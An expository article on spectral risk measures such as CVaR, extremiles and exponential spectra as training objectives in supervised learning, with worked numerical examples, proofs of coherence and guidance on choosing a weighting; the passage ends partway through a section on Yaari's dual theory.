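# Spectral risk measures as training objectives in supervised learning, and how to estimate them

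## Loss distributions, quantiles and the average loss

A spectral risk measure reduces a distribution of losses to one number. It is a weighted average of the distribution's quantiles, with weights that never decrease as the losses get larger. A quantile is the value that a given share of the losses do not exceed. The idea comes from finance, where banks needed to estimate how much a portfolio might lose. Machine learning researchers have since used it as a training objective in place of the average loss, so that the examples a model handles badly count for more.

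Supervised learning starts from examples, each an input paired with its correct output, such as a photograph and the name of what it shows. A model maps inputs to predictions, and a loss function scores each prediction against the truth, with higher scores for worse predictions. For numerical outputs, a common loss is the squared difference between prediction and truth. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. The model class is the set of models that training can choose from, such as all linear functions of the input or all parameter settings of one neural network.

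To choose among them, the learner has a training sample: n independent draws from the same distribution that will produce future cases. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, set out the classical goal, which is to find a model whose expected loss on a new example comes within a small tolerance of the best that the class allows. Nobody knows the distribution, so the learner puts the sample in its place and picks the model h with the smallest average training loss,

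(1/n) · [ℓ(h; z₁) + … + ℓ(h; zₙ)],

where ℓ(h; z) is the loss of model h on example z. This is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" in that phrase means expected loss, an old usage in statistics. In finance and optimisation, a risk measure is any rule that turns a random loss into a single number, and the expected loss is just one of them.

### The distribution function and its inverse

For a fixed model, the loss on a random example is a random number L. Either of two functions completely determines its distribution. The cumulative distribution function F(x) is the probability that L is at most x. The quantile function Q maps a probability back to a loss. For a level t between 0 and 1, Q(t) is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least t. For example, Q(0.95) is the smallest x such that the loss is at most x with probability at least 95%.

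Suppose that a model has these losses on ten examples, in increasing order:

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.8, 5.0

Statisticians call such sorted values order statistics. The ten losses sum to 10, so their mean is 1.0, though eight of them are below that.

The empirical distribution function gives, for each x, the share of the ten losses at or below x. Its graph is a staircase that stays at 0 until x reaches 0.1 and then rises by a tenth at each loss, except at 0.2, which occurs twice and so raises it by two tenths. It reaches 0.5 at x = 0.4 and 0.8 at x = 0.9, then has long flat steps from 0.9 to 1.8 and from 1.8 to 5.0, where it reaches 1. Swapping the axes gives the graph of the empirical quantile function, Q. On the original graph, Q(0.5) is the x-value where a horizontal line drawn from the left at height 0.5 first meets the staircase, so Q(0.5) = 0.4. Similarly, Q(0.8) =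 0.9. With n losses, Q(t) is also the order statistic whose rank is n times t, rounded up, so Q(0.85) is the ninth smallest loss, 1.8.

The area under the quantile function is the mean loss. Here it consists of ten strips, each 0.1 wide and as tall as one of the losses, and their areas total 1.0. Weighting every quantile level equally therefore gives the expected loss, as in the simplest special case in *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026), a paper on worst-case risk.

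### What the average can hide

Call the model above model A, and suppose that model B has these losses on the same number of examples:

0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4

Its mean is also 1.0, so empirical risk minimisation ranks the two models equally. Suppose a fifth of the population belongs to a minority, nobody recorded who belongs to it, and model A's two worst losses fall on minority members. Model A then has an average loss of 0.4 on the majority and 3.4 on the minority. Model B's average loss on the minority is at most 1.3, whichever two of the ten examples belong to it.

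*Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a case of this kind to motivate other objectives. If the pattern that links inputs to outputs differs between the groups, ordinary training can fit the majority's pattern well and the minority's poorly. If the data recorded group membership, computing each group's mean loss would be a simple remedy. Holland and Tanabe list related problems. For example, under extreme class imbalance, even a model with the lowest possible error rate can perform very poorly on the rare classes.

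The mean can still be a reasonable choice. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, finds it reasonable when someone repeats a decision many times, cares little about fluctuations and trusts the assumed distribution. He contrasts this with driverless cars, which need to perform well nearly all the time. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, call the priority on average performance a "substantial value judgement" and observe that practitioners routinely deliberate over the loss function but rarely over the rule that summarises its values.

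### From one quantile to the mean of the tail

A high quantile is an obvious alternative to the mean. In finance, Q(q) is called the value-at-risk, or VaR, at level q. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, describe it as the answer to the odd question of what the minimum loss is in the worst cases. Model A's VaR at level 0.8 is 0.9. If the model's worst loss rose from 5.0 to 500, the mean would jump to 50.5 and the VaR would still be 0.9.

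The 0.8-quantile is also ambiguous. F equals exactly 0.8 from 0.9 up to 1.8, so any value in that range could be called the 0.8-quantile. The definition above takes the left end, 0.9. The definition in *Efficient and Adaptive Estimation of Portfolio Weights with Spectral Risk Measures* (2026) takes the right end, which would make the VaR 1.8.

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages all the quantiles above level q instead of picking one:

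CVaR(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ Q(t) dt, with t running from q to 1.

CVaR at level q is the mean of the worst 1 − q share of the losses. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk or superquantile. At level 0.5, model A's CVaR is the mean of its five largest losses, (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 1.8 + 5.0)/5 = 1.76. At level 0.8 it is (1.8 + 5.0)/2 = 3.4. Model B's figures are 1.16 and 1.3, so CVaR distinguishes two models that have the same mean loss. At level 0 CVaR is the mean of all the losses, and as q approaches 1 it approaches the largest loss.

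In an example from Royset, VaR and CVaR rank two decisions differently. Both decisions have a mean loss of −1/3 (a negative loss is a gain) and the same standard deviation, but the loss can reach 1 under the first and never exceeds 1/3 under the second. At level 0.8, VaR is 0.106 for the first and 0.122 for the second, so minimising VaR selects the first, despite its longer tail. CVaR at the same level is 0.404 for the first and 0.230 for the second, so minimising it selects the second.

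For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile, and many texts describe it that way. This description can fail for a finite sample, whose distribution is not continuous. For model A at level 0.85, the worst 15% of the ten losses consists of all of the 5.0 and half of the 1.8. The integral therefore gives a CVaR of (0.05 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 5.0)/0.15, about 3.93, whereas the mean of the losses at or above Q(0.85) = 1.8 is 3.4 and the mean of those strictly above it is 5.0. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that the integral version does not depend on the convention used for the quantile and that it changes continuously with q. VaR does not change continuously, and for model A it jumps from 0.9 to 1.8 as the level passes 0.8.

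CVaR is also relevant when the data don't record who belongs to the minority. Liu and colleagues suggest that a sensible strategy in this case is to optimise performance on the worst subset of the minority's size, which amounts to minimising CVaR. Model A's CVaR of 3.4 at level 0.8 is the highest mean loss that any fifth of the examples could have, so it is an upper bound on the mean loss of every group that makes up at least a fifth of the sample. Smaller groups can exceed this bound, as does the single example with loss 5.0, which is a tenth of the sample. The bound may also be far too pessimistic for the actual minority, because the worst fifth can just as well consist of mislabelled or hopelessly ambiguous examples.

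Royset explains the same equivalence using two people. One trusts the probabilities but dislikes risk, and compares CVaRs. The other is indifferent to risk but distrusts the probabilities, so computes the worst expected loss from multiplying each probability by a factor between 0 and 1/(1 − q). At level 0.8 the factor can be as high as 5, so each of the ten examples can have a weight of up to 0.5 instead of 0.1. The worst case puts 0.5 on each of the two largest losses, and both people get 3.4.

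Looking beyond the average loss is useful only if the loss can take more than two values. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With error rate p, the CVaR at level q is p/(1 − q), capped at 1. Minimising it is the same as minimising the error rate, except that it cannot distinguish between models whose error rates are both at least 1 − q, because both have a CVaR of 1.

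### Four requirements for a risk measure

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure coherent if it has them all. Finance papers often state these properties for profits, which flips some of the signs. We state them for losses, with ρ as the risk measure and L and M as two losses on the same random example.

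- Monotonicity: if L ≤ M on every example, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M). A model that never does worse than another cannot have the higher risk.
- Translation: ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c for any constant c. A fixed surcharge on every loss raises the risk by exactly that surcharge.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(cL) = cρ(L) for c > 0. If every loss doubles, so does the risk.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M). Adding two losses together, example by example, creates no risk beyond the sum of their separate risks.

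VaR fails the last of these. Royset considers two independent investments, each of which loses 2 per dollar with probability 0.1 and gains 1 per dollar with probability 0.9. At level 0.9, the VaR of a dollar in either one is −1. Putting half a dollar in each reduces the probability of losing 2 from 0.1 to 0.01, but raises the VaR to 0.5 because the probability that at least one investment loses money is 0.19. CVaR at the same level falls from 2 to 0.65.

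CVaR is subadditive, and Acerbi and Tasche (2001) give a short proof for a sample. When two losses L and M are added example by example, the k largest totals come from k examples. The L values of those examples sum to at most the sum of the k largest values of L, and the same holds for M. Together with positive homogeneity, subadditivity makes CVaR convex, meaning that the risk of a mixture of two losses is at most the same mixture of their risks. Convexity helps training because every local minimum of a convex objective is a global minimum.

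The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation is not monotone. In an example adapted from Royset, one model has losses of 0 and 2 on two equally likely examples, and another has losses of 1 and 2 on the same examples. The first model is never worse, but its mean plus two standard deviations is 3, compared with 2.5 for the second, because the formula penalises the unusually low loss as if it were a high one.

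Coherence rules out some bad candidates but doesn't settle how much the tail should count, since both the mean and the largest possible loss satisfy all four requirements. Holland and Haress call CVaR very restrictive because it gives every loss beyond the threshold exactly the same weight. At level 0.5, model A's loss of 0.5 has the same weight as its loss of 5.0, and its loss of 0.4 has none. At level 0.8, replacing the losses 1.8 and 5.0 with 3.4 and 3.4 would leave the CVaR unchanged. Raising all eight of the smaller losses to 0.9 would lift the mean from 1.0 to 1.4, but the CVaR would still be 3.4. A spectral risk is the integral of the quantile function against a more general weighting, which can climb steadily with the level t instead of jumping once from zero to a constant. With a steadily climbing weighting, each of these changes to the losses would change the risk.

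## How a weighting of the quantiles defines a spectral risk measure

Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, asked whether CVaR is the only average over the bad end of a distribution that satisfies the four coherence requirements. It is one member of a large family. A journal published the paper a year later as *Spectral measures of risk* (2002). Each member of the family has a spectrum, a function s on the quantile levels from 0 to 1, and the spectral risk of a loss L with quantile function Q is

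R(L) = ∫ s(t) Q(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

The spectrum has to be non-negative, integrate to 1 and never decrease. Dropping any one of these conditions causes a specific fault.

- **Non-negative.** Suppose s were negative between levels 0.4 and 0.5, where model A's fifth smallest loss sits. Raising that loss from 0.4 to 0.49 would then lower the risk, although the model had got worse.
- **Integral 1.** Adding a constant c to every loss raises every quantile by c, and so raises the risk by c times the integral of s. The integral has to be 1 if a fixed surcharge is to raise the risk by exactly that surcharge.
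- **Non-decreasing.** A larger loss never counts for less than a smaller one. In Acerbi's phrase, a coherent measure "assigns bigger weights to worse cases". VaR fails here, because it puts all its weight on the single level q and none on the levels above it.

The constant spectrum s(t) = 1 gives the mean. A spectrum that is 0 below q and 1/(1 − q) above it gives CVaR at level q. *Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) lists two smoother alternatives. The extremile of order r has s(t) = r t^(r−1), and the exponential spectral risk has s(t) = ρ e^(ρt) / (e^ρ − 1), where ρ > 0 sets how fast the weights grow.

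The integral can be infinite if both the spectrum and the losses are unbounded. Acerbi notes that it is finite if the spectrum is bounded and the loss has a finite mean. For non-negative losses, the spectral risk is at most the mean times the peak weight ‖s‖∞, the largest value of s. For example, the extremile of order 2 has s(t) = 2t and a peak weight of 2, so for these losses it is at most twice the mean.

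### The weights on a finite set of losses

For n equally likely examples the integral becomes a sum. Between levels (i − 1)/n and i/n the quantile function is constant and equal to the i-th smallest loss, ℓ₍ᵢ₎. Splitting the integral into n pieces at these levels gives

R = σ₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + σₙℓ₍ₙ₎, where σᵢ is the integral of s(t) from (i − 1)/n to i/n.

The weights σᵢ inherit the three conditions: they are non-negative, add up to 1 and never decrease with i. Here the n losses are the whole population, but the same sum is also the plug-in estimator when they are a sample from a larger population.

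For s(t) = 2t, the weight is σᵢ = (i/n)² − ((i − 1)/n)² = (2i − 1)/n². With ten losses the weights are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.19, and model A's risk is

0.01 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.2 + … + 0.17 × 1.8 + 0.19 × 5.0 = 1.598.

We can check this independently by considering two of the ten examples drawn at random with replacement. The larger of their two losses has rank i with probability (2i − 1)/100, so the sum above is the expected value of the larger loss. In general, when r is a whole number, the extremile of order r is the expected value of the largest of r independent losses.

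The next table gives the risks of models A and B, whose means are equal, under four spectra.

| Spectral risk | s(t) | Weight on smallest loss | Weight on largest loss | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exponential, ρ = 1 | e^t/(e − 1) | 0.061 | 0.151 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 2t | 0.010 | 0.190 | 1.60 | 1.11 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 0 below 0.5, then 2 | 0 | 0.200 | 1.76 | 1.16 |

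The two changes that left model A's CVaR at level 0.8 unchanged both affect its extremile. Evening out the two largest losses lowers the extremile from 1.60 to 1.57, and raising the eight smaller losses to 0.9 increases it from 1.60 to 1.83.

Acerbi turns a spectrum into finite weights slightly differently, by evaluating it at n grid points and rescaling the values to sum to 1. For the extremile of order 2, this gives model A a risk of 1.66 instead of 1.60. Both sets of weights are valid spectra for ten losses, and the difference in risk goes to zero as n grows, but on small samples two programs can compute different risks for this reason alone.

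### Weighting each loss by its own level

The definition integrates over quantile levels. If the distribution function F is continuous, an average over examples gives the same number:

R(L) = E[ L · s(F(L)) ].

For an example with loss L, F(L) is the share of the population whose loss is no larger than L. When F is continuous, F(L) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and Q(F(L)) = L with probability 1. So the average of s(t)Q(t) over uniform t equals the average of s(F(L)) · L over examples. Holland and Haress base their training procedure on this identity, which they prove by substituting t = F(x) in the integral, under the stronger assumption that F is invertible and differentiable.

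The formula can fail when F is not continuous. For example, if s(t) = 2t and a model's loss is 1 on every example, then F(1) = 1 and s(1) = 2, so the formula gives 2, while the spectral risk is 1. On model A's ten losses it gives 1.70 instead of 1.60, because its weights add up to 1.12 instead of 1. Replacing s(F(x)) with the average of s over all the levels that the value x occupies corrects this. Model A's loss of 0.2 occurs twice and occupies the levels from 0.1 to 0.3, where 2t averages 0.4. Each of the two examples then gets a weight of 0.4/10 = 0.04, the mean of σ₂ = 0.03 and σ₃ = 0.05.

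### A mixture of CVaRs

A non-decreasing spectrum is a stack of steps, and each step is the spectrum of some CVaR, up to scale. Suppose for simplicity that s is differentiable, so that s(t) is s(0) plus the integral of s′(β) from 0 to t. Put this into the definition and swap the order of integration. Each level β then contributes s′(β) times the integral of Q from β to 1, and that integral is (1 − β) CVaR(β). The result is

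R(L) = s(0) · E[L] + ∫ (1 − β) s′(β) CVaR(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to 1.

The coefficients are non-negative because s never decreases. They add up to 1 because the spectral risk and every CVaR equal 1 when the loss is always 1. The spectral risk is therefore a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, with the mean as the CVaR at level 0. If s jumps by h at level β, the CVaR at that level gets a weight of (1 − β)h. *Spectral Risk Measures, With Adaptions For Stochastic Optimization* (Pichler, 2018) gives the general formula and its inverse, in which s(t) is the integral of 1/(1 − β) against the mixing weights on levels up to t.

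For s(t) = 2t, the mixing density is 2(1 − β), which is highest at level 0 and falls to zero at level 1. The exponential spectrum with ρ = 1 puts 1/(e − 1), about 58%, of its weight on the plain mean, which is why it moved model A only from 1.00 to 1.32.

With n examples, the mixture has at most n components, which are the means of the k largest losses for k = 1 to n. The k-th component has weight k(σₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − σₙ₋ₖ), where σ₀ = 0. For the extremile of order 2 on ten losses, the weights rise from 0.02 to 0.18 in steps of 0.02 for k = 1 to 9, and the mean of all ten losses has weight 0.10. Model A's top-k means begin 5.0, 3.4 and 2.57, and the weighted total is again 1.598.

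Every CVaR lies between the mean and the largest loss, so every spectral risk does too. Authors differ over whether the largest possible loss belongs to the family. *Quantifying the degree of risk aversion of spectral risk measures* (van Beesten, 2024) includes it by allowing mixing weight at level 1. Acerbi's definition excludes the largest loss because no ordinary function s can represent that weight. For a finite set of examples, the largest loss does belong, because σₙ = 1 is a valid choice of weights.

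### Coherence and its converse

The mixture makes coherence easy to prove, given that every CVaR is coherent.

A spectral risk is an average of CVaRs with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If L ≤ M on every example, then each CVaR of L is at most the same CVaR of M, and averaging preserves the inequality because the weights are non-negative. Averaging preserves subadditivity for the same reason. Multiplying every loss by c > 0 multiplies every CVaR, and so their average, by c. Adding a constant c to every loss raises every CVaR by c, and the average also rises by c because the weights add up to 1. Subadditivity and the scaling property together make a spectral risk convex, as CVaR is.

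*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that a single quantile is not a convex risk measure. Writing a spectral risk as an average of quantiles, rather than of CVaRs, therefore does not by itself prove that it is coherent. The average is coherent only because the weights increase with the quantile level.

Acerbi also proves that a weighted integral of quantiles is coherent only if its weighting s is non-negative, non-decreasing and integrates to 1 (ignoring changes to s on a set of levels of total length zero, which don't affect the integral). Determining which coherent measures can be written as weighted integrals of quantiles requires two more properties.

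A risk measure ρ is law-invariant if it depends only on the distribution of the loss, so two models with the same loss distribution have the same risk even if they fail on different examples. Two losses L and M are comonotonic if they rise and fall together, meaning that whenever L is larger on one example than on another, M is not smaller. A measure is comonotonic-additive if ρ(L + M) = ρ(L) + ρ(M) for all comonotonic L and M. Subadditivity allows the risk of a sum to be smaller than the sum of the risks, since one loss may be low where the other is high. Comonotonic losses cannot offset each other in this way, so their risks should add.

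Spectral risks are law-invariant because the quantile function depends only on the distribution. They are comonotonic-additive because the quantile function of a sum of comonotonic losses is the sum of their quantile functions. Kusuoka (2001), in *On Law Invariant Coherent Risk Measures*, proved the converse, that every coherent, law-invariant and comonotonic-additive measure on bounded losses is a mixture of CVaRs with unique mixing weights. *Coherence and elicitability (2013)* identifies these mixtures, up to sign, with Acerbi's spectral risk measures.

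Kusuoka's theorem assumes that no single outcome has positive probability and that the risk measure has the Fatou property, meaning that if a sequence of bounded losses converges, the risk of the limit is at most the limit inferior of the risks. A training set violates the first assumption, since each of its n examples has probability 1/n. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (Uğurlu, 2014) characterises the coherent measures, whether or not they are comonotonic-additive, for finitely many equally likely outcomes.

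Kusuoka shows that a law-invariant coherent measure without comonotonic additivity is a supremum over a set of CVaR mixtures, so the mixture that determines the risk can depend on the loss. One such measure is the larger of two spectral risks, CVaR at level 0.5 and the equally weighted average of the mean and the largest loss. For model A the two values are 1.76 and 3.0, so the risk is 3.0. For a second loss that is 1 on model A's five worst examples and 0 on the rest, they are 1 and 0.75, so the risk is 1. The two losses are comonotonic, but their sum has a risk of 3.75 instead of the 4 that comonotonic additivity would require.

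I see no reason to require comonotonic additivity in supervised learning. This property means that one spectrum, fixed in advance, describes the measure completely. Without it, the effective spectrum can change from one model to the next.

### A worst-case reweighting of the data

Now forget the sorting and hand out the weights σ₁, …, σₙ to the examples in any order. If some larger weight sits on a smaller loss than some smaller weight does, swap the two. The weighted total changes by the difference in weights times the difference in losses, which is never negative. Repeated swaps end with the largest weight on the largest loss, the next largest weight on the next largest loss, and so on. Hence

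R = max over all assignments π of σ₁ℓ_π(1) + … + σₙℓ_π(n),

where π(i) is the example that receives the i-th weight. This is the rearrangement inequality, which Kusuoka uses in his proof. Pichler's version covers any distribution: the spectral risk is the largest value of E[L · s(U)] over all random variables U that are uniform between 0 and 1, and the maximum occurs when U rises with L. For continuous F that U is F(L), which brings back the expectation above.

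As with CVaR, the maximum can be read as the choice of an adversary who reweights the data within limits. Allowing averages of different assignments does not raise the maximum, so the adversary may use any weights that add up to 1 and give no k examples more total weight than the sum of the k largest σ's. For the extremile of order 2 with ten examples, the adversary can put at most 0.19 on any one example, 0.36 on any two and 0.51 on any three. For CVaR at level 0.5, the only cap is 0.20 per example.

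Holland and Tanabe place such criteria under distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the one that produced the data. If the population a model is used on is a reweighting of the original one within the limits, the model's expected loss there is at most the spectral risk on the original population. The bound doesn't cover kinds of input that never occurred in the original population, since reweighting can't produce them.

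### Why the weights must not decrease

The maximum also shows that a spectral risk is convex in the model's parameters if each individual loss is, which makes it convenient to minimise. For a fixed assignment, the weighted total is a sum of convex losses with non-negative coefficients, so it is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Mehta and colleagues state this result and stress that it depends on non-decreasing weights. It applies to linear models with squared or cross-entropy loss, but not to neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. The maximum also has kinks where two losses tie, which some training algorithms smooth away.

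Two examples are enough to see what goes wrong with decreasing weights. Let the model be a single number w that it predicts for both examples, and let the correct outputs be 1 and −1. The squared losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The smaller of them is (|w| − 1)² and the larger is (|w| + 1)². With weight σ₁ on the smaller and σ₂ on the larger, the objective is

w² + 1 + 2(σ₂ − σ₁)|w|.

If all the weight is on the smaller loss, so that σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0, the objective is the minimum of two convex functions. It is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1, where the model fits one example perfectly and the other poorly, but it rises to 1 at w = 0, so it is not convex. The objective is still nonconvex with weights 0.6 and 0.4, when its minima are at w = 0.2 and w = −0.2, with a value of 0.96 compared with 1 at w = 0. When σ₂ is at least σ₁, the term in |w| is non-negative and the only minimum is at w = 0.

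Subadditivity fails along with convexity. If one loss takes the values 0 and 1 on the two examples and another takes 1 and 0, the smallest value of each is 0. Their sum is 1 on both examples, so its smallest value is 1, which is greater than 0 + 0.

### Distortion functions

Insurance mathematicians describe the same family through probabilities instead of quantiles. The mean of a non-negative loss is the integral, over all thresholds x from 0 upwards, of the probability that the loss exceeds x. A spectral risk exaggerates these probabilities before integrating:

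R(L) = ∫ g(P(L > x)) dx, where g(u) is the integral of s(t) from 1 − u to 1.

The function g is a distortion function that rises from 0 at u = 0 to 1 at u = 1. Its slope at u is s(1 − u), so g is concave exactly when s never decreases. For s(t) = 2t, g(u) = 2u − u². Model A has a loss above 1.8 with probability 0.1, which g maps to 0.19. Integrating the distorted probabilities over all thresholds gives 1.598 again. For CVaR at level q, g(u) is u/(1 − q), capped at 1.

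Acerbi notes that an insurance paper by Wang on premium calculation, written before the notion of coherence, has a theorem very similar to the one showing that Acerbi's own conditions are necessary. Economists have a version too. Van Beesten uses the integral of s from 0 to t, which is called the dual utility function in Yaari's theory of choice under risk. This function is convex for the same spectra that make g concave, so a paper may associate risk aversion with either convexity or concavity.

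### Neighbouring criteria

A distortion risk measure can use any g that rises from 0 to 1. If g is concave, the measure is either a spectral risk or a mixture that gives some weight to the largest possible loss. VaR is a distortion risk measure but not a spectral one, because its g jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 1 − q and so is not concave.

Trimmed means discard a share of the extreme values and average the rest. Dropping model A's largest loss leaves a mean of 0.56. Holland and Tanabe connect trimming to an old aim in statistics, discarding errant values to estimate the centre better. This makes sense when the largest losses come from mislabelled examples, but it is the opposite of what a spectral risk measure aims to do. Because the weight drops to zero for the largest losses, the objective is no longer convex, as in the example with two outputs.

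Prospect theory, which describes how people choose under risk, typically gives extra weight to both very good and very bad outcomes. Such a weighting first falls and then rises as the level t increases. Mehta and colleagues describe the resulting measures as nonconvex relatives of spectral risks.

Optimised certainty equivalents are another family of risk measures. Each is the smallest value, over all numbers θ, of θ + E[φ(L − θ)], where φ is a convex non-decreasing penalty with φ(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. CVaR is a spectral risk measure and also an optimised certainty equivalent with φ(x) = max(x, 0)/(1 − q). The entropic risk, also called the tilted risk, is an optimised certainty equivalent but not a spectral risk measure, and equals (1/γ) log E[e^(γL)] for a chosen γ > 0.

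The entropic risk applies its exponential to the size of a loss, whereas the exponential spectral risk applies it to the loss's rank. In the training gradient, the largest of ten losses has a weight of 15% under the exponential spectral risk with ρ = 1, whatever its size. Under the entropic risk with γ = 1, model A's loss of 5.0 has a weight of 89%. Doubling all the losses raises model A's entropic risk from 2.81 to 7.70, which is more than double, so the entropic risk is not positively homogeneous and therefore not coherent. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural units multiplies every loss by about 1.44. This can change which model minimises the entropic risk with the same γ, but not which model minimises a spectral risk.

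### Differences in notation

Finance papers often work with gains and treat losses as negative gains. The worst outcomes are then in the low quantiles, so the spectrum has to be non-increasing. Acerbi writes the measure as −∫ φ(p) Q(p) dp, where Q is the quantile function of the gain. The corresponding spectrum for losses is s(t) = φ(1 − t), so the extremile of order 2 has φ(p) = 2(1 − p).

Papers also differ in how they number CVaR levels. Acerbi and Kusuoka use the share of outcomes in the tail as the level, so their level 0.05 is level 0.95 here. Pichler, van Beesten, and Holland and Haress use the same convention as this section. With the tail share α = 1 − β as the level, the mixing density for s(t) = 2t is 2α instead of 2(1 − β).

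The name CVaR is also ambiguous. Acerbi uses it for the conditional expectation, which is not coherent in general, and calls the integral version expected shortfall. Some printed formulas omit the factor 1/(1 − q), including van Beesten's definition of CVaR and the second of the two expressions that Holland and Haress give.

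## Choosing the weighting

Suppose model C has a loss of 3 on every example, while model D has a loss of 5 on 40% of examples and 0 on the rest. Their mean losses are 3 and 2, so empirical risk minimisation selects D. CVaR at level 0.5 is 3 for C and 4 for D, because the worst half of D's examples consists of the 40% with loss 5 and another 10% with loss 0. Minimising CVaR therefore selects C. Both the mean and CVaR are coherent, so coherence alone doesn't determine which model to use.

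### Where three families put their weight

A spectrum gives the worst fraction u of cases a share g(u) of the total weight, where g is the distortion function from the previous section. For CVaR at level q, g(u) is u/(1 − q), capped at 1. For the extremile of order r it is 1 − (1 − u)^r, and for the exponential spectrum it is (1 − e^(−ρu))/(1 − e^(−ρ)). The table compares the families at equal peak weight, first 2 and then 10. The last column gives the steepest slope of s.

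| Spectrum | Worst 1% | Worst 10% | Worst 50% | Peak weight | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 100% | 2 | jump |
| Extremile, r = 2 | 2.0% | 19.0% | 75.0% | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential, ρ = 1.59 | 2.0% | 18.5% | 68.9% | 2 | 3.2 |
| CVaR at level 0.9 | 10.0% | 100% | 100% | 10 | jump |
| Extremile, r = 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 99.9% | 10 | 90 |
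| Exponential, ρ = 10 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% | 10 | 100 |

At equal peak weight, the three families give nearly the same weight to the worst 1% of cases but differ on the rest. With a peak weight of 10, CVaR gives no weight to the best 90% of cases, while the extremile gives them 35% of the total. The worst fraction u of cases can receive at most u times the peak weight, and CVaR gives them that maximum for every u until the total reaches 1. So for any loss distribution, CVaR gives the highest risk of all spectra with the same peak weight.

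These differences can change the choice of model. Model D's risk is 4 under CVaR at level 0.5, 3.2 under the extremile of order 2 and 2.96 under the exponential spectrum with ρ = 1.59. Model C's risk is 3 under all three, so D has the lower risk under the exponential spectrum and C has the lower risk under the other two. A higher peak weight also makes the risk harder to estimate from a sample.

The smoothness of the spectrum determines how abruptly an example's weight changes with its rank. In a sample of 1,000, CVaR at level 0.9 gives the hundredth largest loss a weight of 0.01 and the next largest a weight of 0. Under the extremile of order 10, the weights of neighbouring ranks differ by at most 0.00009. The objective's kinks at ties are therefore large at CVaR's threshold and small for the smooth spectra. Mehta and colleagues point out that extremiles of order between 1 and 2 are not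 smooth in this sense either, because the slope of their spectrum goes to infinity at level 0.

van Beesten puts all spectral risks on one scale by giving each a degree of risk aversion between 0 and 1. CVaR at level q has degree q. For any other spectrum the degree depends on the tail of the losses. It is the level at which CVaR would give the same risk on a loss from a generalised Pareto distribution, the family that approximates how far a loss exceeds a high threshold. The extremile of order 2 has degree 0.33 for uniform losses, 0.39 for exponentially distributed losses and 0.44 for losses with a tail just heavy enough to make the variance infinite. As the tail becomes so heavy that even the mean diverges, the degree approaches 0.5, which is 1 minus the reciprocal of the peak weight.

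This scale helps calibrate one spectrum against another. On exponentially distributed losses, the extremile of order 7 has degree 0.797, so a practitioner who is satisfied with CVaR at level 0.8 on such losses but wants a smooth spectrum can use it instead.

### A minority of unknown size

A spectrum can express beliefs about the size of a disadvantaged group that the data do not record. If the group makes up a known share α of the population, the matching spectrum is that of CVaR at level 1 − α, as in the first section. When α is unknown, as it often is, the learner can assign probabilities to the possible sizes, take the worst mean loss that a group of each size could have, and minimise the average of these losses under those probabilities. This average is a mixture of CVaRs, so it is a spectral risk.

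Conversely, every spectrum corresponds to beliefs about the group's size. The extremile of order 2 corresponds to a density of 2α, so the average size is 67% of the population and the probability of a group smaller than a tenth is only 1%. For the extremile of order 10, the average size is 18% and that probability is 26%. The extremile of order 2 is therefore a poor match for someone worried about a minority of 5%.

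The peak weight is the average of 1/α under these beliefs, so small groups have a large effect on it. If every size from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the spectrum is s(t) = −ln(1 − t), whose peak weight is infinite. If every size from 5% to 100% is equally likely, the peak weight is about 3.2, compared with 20 for CVaR at level 0.95, which assumes a group of exactly 5%. However, the mixture gives a weaker guarantee. CVaR at level 0.95 is an upper bound on the mean loss of any group of 5% or more, whereas in a mixture, low CVaRs for large groups can offset a high CVaR for a small one.

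### A stated attitude to risk

Economists usually model risk aversion with expected utility theory, which transforms each outcome by a utility function and averages the results. For losses, a risk-averse person's transformation is convex, so one loss of 10 is worse than two losses of 5. *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk* (Yaari, 1987) developed an alternative that transforms the probabilities instead of the outcomes.

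The two theories differ in one axiom. Under expected utility theory's independence axiom, someone who prefers L to M must also prefer a lottery that yields L with probability λ and a third prospect N otherwise to one that yields M with probability λ and N otherwise. Yaari's version mixes payments instead of probabilities. In EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, the mixture of L and N has the quantile function λQ_L + (1 − λ)Q_N. The other axioms require a complete and consistent ranking that depends only on the distributions, changes continuously with them and respects an improvement at every quantile.

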